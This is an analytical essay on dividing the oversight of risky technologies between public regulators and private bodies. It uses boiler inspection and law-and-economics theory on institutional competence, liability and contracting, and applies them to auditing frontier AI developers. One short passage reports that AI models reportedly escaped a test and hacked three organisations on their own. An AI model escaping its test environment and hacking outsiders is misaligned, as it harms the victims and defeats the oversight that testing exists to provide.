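# Choosing between public regulation and private governance by institutional competence

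## What is being divided between public and private bodies?

Public and private bodies both oversee risky activities, and in many industries they share the work. In public regulation, a state body makes and enforces rules under legal authority, as when a government agency certifies airliners. In private governance, bodies outside the state set standards, test, certify or discipline, with or without state backing. For example, a laboratory may test toasters for a fee and let the ones that pass carry its mark.

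Overseeing a new technology involves deciding how much harm is tolerable, turning that decision into requirements an engineer can follow, and inspecting the machine. One body doesn't have to do all of this. People arguing about a new technology tend to start by asking whether the state should regulate the industry or the industry should regulate itself, but that choice is too coarse to be much use because it treats oversight as a single job.

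### The functions of oversight

Julia Black's *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002) draws on cybernetics, the study of control systems, to argue that a system of control must be able to set a standard, gather information and change behaviour. A thermostat, for example, has a chosen temperature, a thermometer and a switch for the heating, and if any one of these were missing it could not control the temperature. Black defines regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" towards some intended outcome. This definition does not specify who makes the attempt or require it to succeed, so a body that fails to change behaviour can still be a regulator.

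For deciding who should do what, information-gathering needs a further split. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and separated developing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all of these steps. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect the evidence and judge it, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Watching the auditors is a job of its own, so the full list of regulatory functions comes to six:

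- Setting the goal: deciding which harms to prevent and how much risk to accept.
- Writing the standard: turning the goal into requirements specific enough for an outsider to check.
- Gathering evidence: inspecting, testing, reading records, interviewing staff.
- Judging the evidence: deciding whether what the inspector found meets the standard.
- Enforcing: making a failure to comply costly, through a fine, a lost certificate or an order to stop.
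- Supervising: licensing the bodies that do the other work, reviewing what they do and hearing complaints against them.

The tasks being divided require different things. Writing a standard for pressure valves takes engineering knowledge, but engineers have no special claim to decide how many deaths from burst valves a society should accept. Closing a factory takes legal power, which expertise does not provide.

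The Cato Institute makes this point in a commentary on proposals for an AI version of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Such a body might write testing standards, accredit auditors, inspect laboratories, settle disputes, certify models, suspend releases and impose fines. The Institute argues that it would be a mistake to give all these jobs to one private organisation, because they need different expertise and create different risks. Even readers who reject that conclusion can accept that the jobs differ, and a proposal for "an AI regulator" is hard to assess until its backers say which jobs the regulator would do.

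### An example: steam boilers

In the United States, several kinds of public and private bodies divide the work of preventing steam boiler explosions. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private organization, publishes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which sets out how to build safe boilers, but ASME has no power to make anyone follow it.

That power comes from the states. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *Recommended Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Legislation* (2005) is a model act that state legislatures can copy or adapt. According to its introduction, technical guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law". Under the model act, the governor appoints a nine-member board, which may adopt the ASME Code as its rules. After a public hearing and publication, those rules have the force of law. Alabama's own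 construction rules incorporate the 2017 edition of the Code, according to the National Board's *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*. In South Carolina, a boiler that conforms to the Code counts as meeting the legal requirement for new installations, under the act that the South Carolina Department of Labor, Licensing and Regulation publishes.

The inspectors often work for insurance companies rather than for the state or the owner. The ASME text that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes with its state code requires inspectors to pass a written examination under state or provincial rules and to work for an accredited agency. That agency may be the inspection arm of a state, city or Canadian province, or a company that writes boiler insurance. Insurers are a sensible choice because they have to pay when a boiler bursts, which gives them their own reason to look for cracks.

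After an inspection under the model act, the agency has 30 days to file a report with the state's chief inspector. If the boiler complies, the chief inspector issues a certificate stating the maximum pressure at which the owner may run it. Running a boiler without a certificate is a misdemeanour, and each day can count as a separate offence. The state can suspend the certificate at any time if it shows that the boiler endangers the public or breaks the rules. An owner who disagrees can appeal to the board and then to a court. The state can also suspend the licence of an inspector who proves incompetent or falsifies a report.

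Boiler safety cannot usefully be classed as either public or private, because engineers write the standard, insurers' inspectors gather the evidence, and the state enforces and supervises. The model act mixes these roles further. All nine board members must have experience with boilers or pressure vessels, and only one of them represents the public, so the trade has a large say in the body that makes the law. Although the act is a criminal statute, it also lets a company with a competent inspection department inspect its own boilers if the board approves. The company then needs no inspection certificate for them, but it must keep accessible records, promptly report unsafe equipment and send the state a signed statement each year.

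### The range of arrangements

There are still some common patterns. Roughly in order of how much the state does, they run as follows.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks the firms | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | A private body | The firm, or a tester it hires | Nothing beyond ordinary law |
| Industry self-regulation | An industry body | The industry body | Stays in the background, perhaps with a threat to step in |
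| Licensed private verifiers | The state, or a private body whose standard the state accepts | Private verifiers with a state licence | Licenses the verifiers and can remove them |
| Co-regulation | An industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body | Approves rules, reviews decisions, can act on its own |
| Direct public supervision | A state agency | The agency's own staff | Everything |

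Companies can face pressure to meet voluntary standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation. Companies choose to pay for its certification when buyers avoid products that lack a trusted outsider's approval. The pressure comes from customers, so it works only where they notice and care whether a product is certified.

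The boundary between self-regulation and co-regulation moves over time. When Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, it left stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve the exchanges' rules and review their disciplinary decisions, and the arrangement became, in effect, co-regulation. A related academic concept is "enforced self-regulation", which the criminologist John Braithwaite developed in a 1982 article. According to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite gave businesses a significant part in making regulation succeed but kept the state central in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

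Boiler inspection agencies are licensed private verifiers. The proposed equivalent for AI is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private verifier that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers.

The table's order is approximate, and one regime can fit several rows. Boiler oversight, for example, has a privately written code, licensed inspectors and a state official who can shut the equipment down. A regime's label is a convenient summary, but how functions are allocated determines who can stop a dangerous machine.

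### Institutional competence

Once the functions are separated, each must be assigned to an institution. The usual standard for choosing one is institutional competence, which means how well an institution can do a given task compared with the available alternatives, given its information, incentives, resources and authority. Because the standard is comparative, a government testing team with gaps in its skills may still be the most competent body for a test if the only other candidate is the firm whose product is being tested.

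The idea of institutional competence comes from American law schools, where it began as a question about courts. In *The Making of "The Legal Process"* (1994), Eskridge and Frickey trace it to the Supreme Court justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis, who argued that legislatures were better placed than courts to make social policy. Felix Frankfurter, later a justice himself, generalised the argument. He held that each organ of government has a special competence, and that good government depends on working out which institution should make which decision. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks of Harvard built a course on this idea, and their 1958 teaching materials, *The Legal Process*, gave the legal process school its name, though no publisher printed them until 1994.

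Hart's favourite exercise was an 1854 case, *Norway Plains*, about a railway's liability for goods that it stored after carrying them. Students followed the same problem through private dealings, court rulings, legislation and agency regulation. Hart thought the judge in the case inevitably had to make law, but faulted him for asking what would be a good rule instead of reasoning from existing statutes and decisions. Walter Gellhorn, who worked with Hart on earlier materials, argued that courts are poorly equipped to collect the social and economic facts on which policy depends, while a legislature can investigate, appoint a commission or delegate to an agency. In Hart's view, an agency could find facts as a legislature does and take one problem at a time as a court does.

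The order of questions carries over from this to regulation. Hart wrote that for intractable problems, law should first seek "not final answers but an acceptable procedure for getting acceptable answers". That means settling who decides, and how, before arguing about what they should decide.

Lon Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) sets out a test for which tasks suit a court. For Fuller, the defining feature of a court is that the affected parties take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. A task suits a court only if that participation stays meaningful, which it does not in "polycentric" tasks, where every part of the answer changes every other part. Fuller's example was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the lawyers have no single issue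 to argue. Setting the price of aluminium suits a court even less, because each possible price affects a different set of people. Fuller saw two suitable methods for such tasks, managerial direction and contract, and he stressed that whether a task is polycentric is a matter of degree.

Fuller's test sorts some regulatory functions. A tribunal can decide whether a particular boiler meets the code, because the question involves one owner, one machine and a written rule. How safe boilers in general should be is a polycentric question, because a stricter rule shifts costs among makers, owners, insurers and neighbours in ways that depend on the rule.

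Hart and Sacks counted private parties among the lawmakers, so their question about courts and agencies extends fairly naturally to insurers and engineering societies, though it is less clear that their method can answer it. Duncan Kennedy's *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* (2022), a critique he first wrote as a law student in 1970, summarizes their reasoning that the skills that suit an institution to one task unfit it for another, so institutions should keep to the tasks "they are good for". Kennedy then argues that the legal materials conflict, and that judges in high-stakes cases must rely on moral or political views, however committed they are to excluding them. He also finds the theory indeterminate on the border between private and public ordering, which is the border at issue here. That criticism seems right as far as it goes. An analyst who asks which institution is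 competent has a reason to compare institutions, but not the result of the comparison, or even a procedure for comparing bodies that are all flawed. The legal scholar Neil Komesar later tried to provide such a procedure.

### Why the question is pressing for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are models that can handle many kinds of task. Brundage and colleagues include models no more than a year behind the best, so the set keeps changing. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Statutes usually define the term by computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to measure.

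An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. For example, it might test how well a model can break into a computer network. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines whether a company's claims are accurate and whether it meets the applicable standards. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the break-in test properly, whether the safeguards it advertises exist, and whether staff follow the company's own safety policy. Stein and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that developers, private third parties and public bodies can all do this work. Government AI safety institutes already act as public auditors.

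Dividing responsibility between public and private bodies is hard because the people who understand the systems best work for a few firms, while much of the possible harm would fall on everyone else. Developers' information about their products remains largely proprietary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and competition can force them to choose between releasing a product sooner and spending more on reducing its risks. Brundage and colleagues describe the same conflict inside the companies, where safety teams can be pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early. They add that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts to do the testing themselves. Private evaluators can be more nimble, but they depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

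AI models have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, said its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations on their own (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before.

In the boiler arrangement, private experts do the technical work and the state holds the power to stop. Inspectors work from a detailed published code, and the model act gives state inspectors a legal right to enter premises where someone is building or installing a boiler. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, standards for frontier AI were still nascent, evaluators typically worked under confidential one-off contracts, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment. The boiler arrangement looks attractive for frontier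 AI, but a legislature that copied it would first need somebody to write the code and would also have to secure access for outside evaluators.

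## How can institutions that are all imperfect be compared?

Every institution that could oversee a frontier developer has obvious faults. Government agencies are short of experts, private auditors want repeat business, and the developers themselves have products to sell. Pointing out the faults of any one of them does little to show who should do the job, because somebody still has to do it.

Economists often found a fault in a market, such as a monopoly or a factory that polluted its neighbours' air, and concluded that the government should step in. In 1964, the economist Ronald Coase objected that governments fail too, so the argument also needs an estimate of how the government would actually perform. He thought that contemplating an optimal system had mostly done harm because it distracted economists from how the available arrangements work in practice. Cole quotes him in *The Varieties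 of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013) as saying that we are "choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing institution with an ideal one, finding the existing one wanting, and recommending a change. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with other real institutions. He listed three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes: "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "people could be different". All three turn up in arguments about oversight. A critic may show that private auditors miss things and assume that public inspectors would not. Another may treat the cost of gathering information as waste, although any inspector would incur it. A third may blame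 an institution for the self-interest of its staff, then imagine a replacement with selfless staff.

The mistake is hard to avoid even when you know about it. Cole points out that Demsetz had made it himself two years earlier, in a famous article on property rights. Demsetz argued that private ownership was better because a group sharing a resource would find it very costly to agree on rules for using it. But he never estimated the cost of converting the shared resource into private property. Cole also describes how a whole society can make this mistake. A market failure leads to a government programme, the programme fails, and people call for a return to the market, without anyone having compared the two.

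### Komesar and the costs of taking part

Coase and Demsetz said what to compare, but not how to predict which institution will do worse. Neil Komesar's *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) offers a way to make that prediction. Komesar argues that legal scholars spend too much effort on choosing the right social goal and too little on choosing the institution that will pursue it. Two people can agree that boilers should not explode and still disagree about whether to rely on buyers, legislators or judges to prevent explosions. Komesar compares the market, the political process and the courts.

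He mainly objects to "single institutional" analysis, in which a scholar examines one institution alone and draws a conclusion about who should decide. David Skeel explains in *Thirty Years of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (*Wisconsin Law Review*, 2013) that this can go wrong in either direction. Courts are bad at dealing with product flaws that do a little harm to each of many people, but markets and legislatures may be worse at it. Courts may also be good at a task that another institution would do better.

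Komesar predicts how an institution will perform by looking at who takes part in it. People take part in a market by buying, refusing to buy or bargaining, in politics by voting or lobbying, and in the courts by suing. This takes money and effort, because they have to find out that something affects them, organise with others and get a hearing. They will do so only if they each have enough at stake, so participation depends on how a loss is spread as well as how large it is.

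Suppose dust from a cement works does $1 million of damage, and a filter that would stop it costs $400,000. If the damage falls on ten neighbours who lose $100,000 each, any of them can afford a lawyer, and together they could buy the filter. If it falls on 100,000 residents who lose $10 each, hardly any of them will spend a day finding out where the dust comes from. The filter is equally worthwhile in both cases, but the residents don't bargain, sue or lobby, while the owner, with $400,000 at stake, can pay people to do all three. Komesar analysed a real dispute of this type, the 1970 case *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*.

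Komesar uses the term minoritarian bias for cases where a few people with a lot at stake prevail over many people with a little at stake, as when an industry drafts its own legislation. He is equally concerned about majoritarian bias, where the many ignore heavy losses that they impose on a few. Shaffer's *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* (2013) gives the example of American security policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most people had good reason to want more security, but minorities felt the worst effects. Majoritarian bias is more likely when an issue is simple enough for ordinary voters to follow, since voting itself takes little effort, while minoritarian bias is more likely when the issue is obscure.

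The kind of bias affects which remedy is worth trying. Suing is expensive, so courts are more useful to a few people with large losses than to a crowd with small ones. Cole describes how Komesar applied this to regulatory takings, which are rules that reduce the value of someone's land. The legal scholar Richard Epstein wanted courts to award compensation for far more of them. Komesar replied that most such rules come from interest-group pressure, which is minoritarian, and that compensation makes this worse because taxpayers pay for it while the interest group keeps the benefit. Epstein's rule would also bring in more cases than the courts could handle without becoming a very different institution. Komesar concluded that landowners might do better to put up with the legislature, even though it caused much of the problem.

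The conditions that make a market work badly often make politics and courts work badly too. As more people are affected and the subject becomes more complicated, bargaining gets harder, voters understand less, and lawsuits cost more. This is the most useful part of Komesar's framework for dividing public and private oversight, because it undercuts the usual inference from "the market can't handle this" to "the state should". The inference can still be right, but only if the state deteriorates less than the market does. Frontier AI is very technical, and it involves a few developers with enormous stakes and a large public whose individual stakes are hard to estimate, so any institution in charge of it will probably have trouble.

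The framework needs some extension to fit this topic because, as Shaffer notes, Komesar works with broad types of institution and doesn't explicitly deal with administrative agencies or the many forms of private governance. But an analyst can also ask who takes part in those bodies. The answer is fairly clear for the boiler board, which the trade dominates. Public agencies can have the same problem less visibly. Wendy Wagner, in the *Wisconsin Law Review* symposium, argues that well-meant procedural requirements at agencies may discourage some affected groups from taking part. The right to comment on a proposed rule doesn't help these groups much if they lack the resources to read it.

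### Could anyone put the alternative in place?

A comparison between imperfect institutions can still be unfair if one exists and the other is only a proposal. The economist Oliver Williamson suggested a criterion for such cases, which he called remediableness. An existing arrangement is inefficient only if somebody can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with an expected net gain. If nobody can, the analyst should presume that the arrangement is efficient, however bad it looks beside an ideal.

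A comparison between institutions should include the cost of moving from one to the other. Suppose that private inspectors miss faults that cost the public $10 million a year, and that a public inspectorate with the same running costs would reduce this to $7 million. The inspectorate would save $3 million a year, but if it costs $50 million to set up, it will take almost 17 years to pay for itself, even without discounting future gains. A legislature that expects the technology to be unrecognisable in ten years should keep the private inspectors and perhaps look for a cheaper way to improve them.

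Williamson's criterion is biased towards whatever already exists. If an industry can block every reform, then no reform is implementable, and a bad arrangement passes the test because of the power that makes it bad. Williamson did treat the presumption of efficiency as rebuttable. I think it is best to distinguish costs that any reformer would have to pay, such as training inspectors, from opposition that a determined legislature could overcome. The presumption is also weaker in a young industry, where the existing arrangement may be the first one that anybody tried.

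### Private wrongdoing and state abuse

Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) graph this comparison in *The New Comparative Economics*. They sort the losses that institutions should control into two kinds. "Disorder" means losses that private parties cause, for example through theft, fraud, negligence, monopoly pricing or bribing judges. "Dictatorship" means losses that the state and its agents cause, whether by seizing property or through milder abuses, such as a regulator helping established firms keep out competitors. A state with more power to control private wrongdoing also has more power to abuse, so a society can usually reduce one kind of loss only by accepting more of the other.

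Four strategies, in order of increasing state power, are private ordering, private litigation, regulation and state ownership. To govern the sale of company shares, for example, a society could rely on sellers' desire to keep a good reputation, let cheated buyers sue, set up an agency that requires disclosures and inspects the books, or have the state sell all shares itself. It could also combine strategies. The state can write the disclosure rules and leave investors to enforce them in court, where the rules make a case easier to prove and a judge harder to sway. Self-regulation without state backing counts as private ordering, which includes industry associations that guarantee quality and punish cheats.

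The institutional possibility frontier is a curve showing the least private wrongdoing a society can achieve at each level of state abuse. Djankov and colleagues measure the losses from both in the same units, so the best point on the curve is the one with the smallest sum. They assume that each increase in state power reduces private wrongdoing by less than the previous one. If A is the loss from state abuse and f(A) is the loss from private wrongdoing, the total A + f(A) is smallest where f′(A) = −1. At that point, accepting one more unit of abuse would prevent one unit of wrongdoing. The assumption can fail. Price controls, for example, may increase both losses by giving officials favours to hand out and buyers a reason to bribe them.

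An example with invented numbers shows why the best choice depends on the state. Each cell gives the loss from private wrongdoing, then the loss from state abuse.

| Strategy | Capable state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Private ordering | 60 + 0 = 60 | 60 + 0 = 60 |
| Litigation | 36 + 4 = 40 | 48 + 8 = 56 |
| Regulation | 16 + 14 = 30 | 38 + 28 = 66 |
| State ownership | 10 + 32 = 42 | 35 + 64 = 99 |

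The weak state differs from the capable one in that its officials prevent only half as much private wrongdoing and do twice as much damage through abuse. Regulation is the best choice in the capable state, at 30, while litigation is the best choice in the weak state, at 56.

The step from litigation to regulation shows why. In the capable state, this step prevents 20 units of wrongdoing and adds 10 units of abuse, while in the weak state it prevents 10 and adds 20. Either change alone would have left litigation and regulation tied, so litigation is the better choice only because both changed. A weak state that copies the capable state's regulator ends up with a loss of 66, which is worse than the 60 it would have had with no state involvement. Litigation also gets worse in the weak state, because courts are part of the state, but it relies on the state less than regulation does.

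The best choice can also shift towards the state. Djankov and colleagues discuss the United States between 1887 and 1917, when regulatory agencies took over much of the courts' role in controlling business. In their account, private lawsuits had worked tolerably well while the parties were roughly equal. Then railways and other large firms began to injure workers and passengers on a new scale, and could hire better lawyers than their victims or bribe the judge. Private wrongdoing grew, courts became less able to restrain it, and government was becoming more open, so the benefits of regulation came to outweigh its drawbacks. Djankov and colleagues expect that the state's greater power also led to more capture, but they think the country was still better off overall.

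Shleifer, one of the five authors, later argued that regulation is so common more because courts fail to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially than because markets fail. A reply, *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, contends that bias and subversion afflict regulators as well as courts, and that neither is always better. That seems right to me, and the frontier gives no reason to think otherwise, since which institution is better depends on the frontier's shape. Djankov and colleagues say that only empirical work can establish that shape for a particular country and industry. But nobody can measure state abuse and private fraud in the same units, so in practice the frontier is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating an answer.

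### Is the method too vague to guide a decision?

If the numbers are mostly unavailable, a sceptic may suspect that comparative analysis lets people reach whatever conclusion they started with. Shaffer, a strong advocate of Komesar's approach, sets out several versions of this worry.

The direction of bias can depend on how the analyst describes the situation. Economists usually see import tariffs as an example of minoritarian bias, because a few producers gain while many consumers each pay slightly more. But free trade can impose severe losses on a few people for the benefit of many, which looks like majoritarian bias. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but the first is a reason to distrust tariffs and the second is a reason to distrust free trade. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because participation and institutions shape each other. For this reason, Shaffer calls Komesar's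 approach an analytic framework rather than a theoretical model.

Other critics say the approach leaves too much out. It concentrates on incentives, but organisations also have habits and ways of thinking that survive a change in incentives. It can also be static. If a legislature gives a task to one body, others will react, and the arrangement the analyst evaluated may not last. Shaffer believes the framework can accommodate these considerations, but each addition makes it harder to use for someone who has to decide quickly.

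The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule drew the strongest conclusion from this difficulty. He agreed that the choice between institutions depends on facts, but thought the facts were "intractable in practice", so he recommended one policy for all cases: judges should stick to the text of a statute and, where it is ambiguous, leave its interpretation to agencies or legislatures. William Eskridge, reviewing Vermeule's book, accused him of "agency nirvana". I think this is a good reply, because agencies have faults of their own, and a policy of always deferring to them still rests on a comparison between agencies and courts, which Vermeule made once for every case.

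Shaffer makes a modest case for the framework. He says it is hard to apply, but better than simple models whose assumptions settle the answer in advance, or sweeping critiques that give no help with a concrete case. He adds that it is empty without study of how institutions actually behave, which he illustrates from his own research. As a young academic he went to Geneva to study the World Trade Organization, believing that it favoured trade over the environment. Officials from developing countries lectured him on how his questions reflected a rich-country view. He later went to Thailand to investigate an American ban on shrimp from countries whose trawlers lacked escape devices for sea turtles. He learned that luxury hotels were destroying the turtles' nesting sites, and that the United States had offered almost no transition period and no money for the equipment. He came back much more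 cautious about recommending how judges should read trade rules.

What the method does provide is a set of questions that an analyst must put to every candidate, including the favoured one:

- Who will take part in this body's decisions, and who will find it too expensive?
- How much private wrongdoing will remain if this body does the job?
- What abuses will its powers make possible?
- What would it cost to set up, and who could block it?

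These questions rule out some bad arguments even before criteria for particular tasks, such as Steven Shavell's, make them more specific. Someone who rejects a public agency because the industry would capture it has to explain why the industry wouldn't capture a private auditor that it pays. The same standard of evidence also has to apply to both. Someone who demands statistical proof that government inspections prevent accidents can't accept a plausible story about auditors protecting their reputations as evidence that private audits do.

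Peter Swire's contribution to the *Wisconsin Law Review* symposium may be the best evidence that the method's results don't just reflect its user's politics. Swire applied it to several problems in information policy and got different answers. He judged that national regulation had been right for medical privacy, despite its flaws. For privacy on the early internet, he thought that industry self-regulation, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing companies' promises, had quite possibly been the best choice. By 2013 he preferred legislation, partly because people had by then developed the means to write, enforce and comply with basic privacy rules. On cybersecurity he saw market failures, but doubted that a law would really improve security, and he admitted that he had no convincing strategy. Another expert could dispute any of these judgements, but a critic of the one on cybersecurity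 would know to argue about whether some particular law would make computers harder to break into.

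## Which features of a task favour a public or a private body?

A firm that expects to pay for any harm it causes may already have good reason to be careful, so the state can leave precautions to the firm and accidents to the courts. Otherwise, a public agency or a contractor has to write a safety standard and check compliance before anything goes wrong. Economists have developed tests for deciding whether such oversight is worth setting up and who should provide it.

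### When lawsuits are enough

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, a firm chooses its own precautions and pays its victims if it harms them. Under safety regulation, a public authority requires certain precautions whether or not an accident ever happens. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the final version in 1984. He identified four features that determine which method is better:

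- Knowledge: if the firm understands the risk better than the authority does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the decision to the firm.
- Ability to pay: if the harm could exceed the firm's assets, liability gives the firm too little reason to be careful, which favours regulation.
- Escaping suit: if victims may never sue, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to its source, this also favours regulation.
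- Administrative cost: courts and lawyers cost money only after an accident, while inspectors cost money all the time, so liability tends to be cheaper when accidents are rare.

An example with invented numbers shows why ability to pay matters. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do $1 billion of damage to the neighbours. If the firm spends nothing on safety, the chance of an accident is 10%, and spending x million dollars reduces it to 10% divided by 1 + x. The total cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest when the firm spends $9 million, which cuts the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $10 million, for a total of $19 million. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would choose this level, because it would bear the total cost itself.

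Now suppose the firm owns only $160 million. An accident can't cost it more than that, so it spends just $3 million on precautions. The chance of an accident is then 2.5%, and the total cost to society rises to $28 million. This can happen even if the firm understands the danger perfectly well, because another $6 million of precautions would save it only $2.4 million, while sparing the neighbours $15 million in expected harm.

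Lawyers call such a firm "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that it may also take on projects that nobody should undertake. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay most of them. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes as much care as the court requires escapes liability completely. If the court required $9 million of precautions from the chemical firm, the firm would comply once it had more than $250 million in assets, a quarter of the possible harm. With $160 million, it would still find it cheaper to be negligent.

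Regulation's weakness in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, is that the authority can't tell which firms are especially dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them. A firm facing liability minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where x is its spending on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. The two objectives match only if victims are certain to sue (q = 1) and the firm can pay for all the harm (y ≥ h).

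To compare the two methods, suppose $1 billion is only the average harm. Half the plants in the industry could do $40 million of damage, and the other half $1.96 billion. The best uniform standard is still $9 million, which is far too strict for the low-hazard plants and too lax for the high-hazard ones. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Method | Low-hazard plant spends | High-hazard plant spends | Average total cost per plant |
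|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal precautions | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Liability, firms own $160 million | 1 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Liability, firms own $1.21 billion | 1 | 10 | 15.4 |
| Liability, firms can pay in full, victims sue a quarter of the time | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Uniform standard of $9 million | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Standard of $1 million, plus liability with suits a quarter of the time | 1 | 6 | 18.5 |

Regulation is much better than liability if the firms are poor, and worse if they are rich. If they can pay in full but victims seldom sue, the two methods work equally well, and a combination is better than either. The $1 million standard makes the low-hazard plants spend that amount instead of nothing, while the threat of suits still makes the high-hazard plants spend $6 million. Shavell found that it is generally best to use both methods unless liability is very weak or works perfectly, often with a less demanding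 standard than regulation alone would need.

Private insurers have a reason to insist on precautions because they pay for accidents, but firms with few assets won't want much insurance. In Shavell's 1986 paper, someone who owns $30,000 and buys cover for a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would otherwise never pay. Shavell (2005) examines two remedies, a minimum asset requirement and compulsory insurance, the second of which appears in some proposals for AI. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe precautions. They can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but if they can't tell how well it trains its operators, insurance gives the utility less reason to train them.

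The knowledge criterion can favour either a public or a private body. An authority may know about an industry-wide danger that individual firms underestimate, although people usually assume that a firm knows its own business best. Shavell's model shows that a standard can correct for this underestimation. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, also notes that liability uses what victims know about how harm happened, which is an advantage only if victims can observe this more easily than the state can.

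The same article reports estimates that the legal system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Even so, Shavell (2012) argues that a negligence rule has an inherent cost advantage, because courts examine a firm's conduct only when harm has occurred. They can therefore examine it in more detail than a regulator could.

Courts also make mistakes, which can favour regulation even if firms have plenty of money. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from starting useful activities. A safety standard set in advance can reduce that risk if compliance protects a firm from suits, or at least reduces the penalty. A legislature that worries about both this lost activity and the inadequate safety Shavell describes has to decide how much protection from lawsuits a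 firm should earn by meeting the standard.

### When the checking can go to a contractor

An industry's inspectors don't have to be civil servants. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) modelled whether a government should provide a service with its own staff or pay a contractor. If the government could write down everything it wanted, the choice wouldn't matter, because it could give staff and contractors the same terms. In practice contracts have gaps, and whoever controls the facility decides anything the contract doesn't cover.

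Their main example is a prison. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e) in ways the contract allows, for example by hiring less capable guards. Society wants to maximise c(e) − b(e) − e, so the best effort satisfies c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A private contractor keeps the savings and ignores the loss of quality, so it increases effort until c′(e) = 1. A public manager needs the government's permission to make changes, and the two bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e). The manager therefore cares about quality, but has less reason to make an effort because they get at most half the gain.

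Suppose that c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = 3√e. The best effort is 0.25, which saves 2, lowers quality by 1.5 and costs 0.25 in effort, for a net gain of 0.25. The contractor chooses an effort of 4. This saves 8, but it lowers quality by 6 and costs 4 in effort, for a net loss of 2. A public manager whom the government can't replace chooses 0.0625, for a net gain of about 0.19. Both get it wrong, but the public manager's excessive caution costs society only 0.06, while the contractor's excessive cost-cutting costs it 2.25. (Hart and colleagues assume that the damage rises at least in proportion to effort. A square root breaks that assumption, but the solution still works because the net saving has diminishing returns.)

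Managers can also put effort into improving quality, and contractors can have an advantage here. A contractor with a good idea has to persuade the government to pay for it, and gets half the gain. An irreplaceable public manager also gets half, but a replaceable one gets less, because the government can hire somebody else to carry out the idea and still keep part of its value.

Suppose that effort i on improvements adds 8√i to quality. The contractor's improvements bring society a net gain of 12, but its cost-cutting causes a loss of 2, leaving 10. An irreplaceable public manager achieves the same 12 and avoids the loss, for a total of about 12.2. If the government could get half the value of the manager's ideas without him, his share would fall from a half to a quarter, and the total to about 7.1. The contractor would then be the better choice, even though it still cuts costs too much.

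In the model, private provision is better when cost-cutting does little damage, or when a contract or competition can prevent the damage. It is also better when improvements are valuable and public employees have little to gain from making them. Hart and colleagues think rubbish collection meets the first condition. Weapons manufacture is also a good candidate for private provision because a government can specify how a weapon must perform, and because innovation matters so much.

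One weak point of the model is its assumption that public managers are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* criticises this assumption and instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control, which it explains by softer limits on public budgets. If that is right, an agency's incentives might change with how the government finances it, so an analyst shouldn't treat them as fixed.

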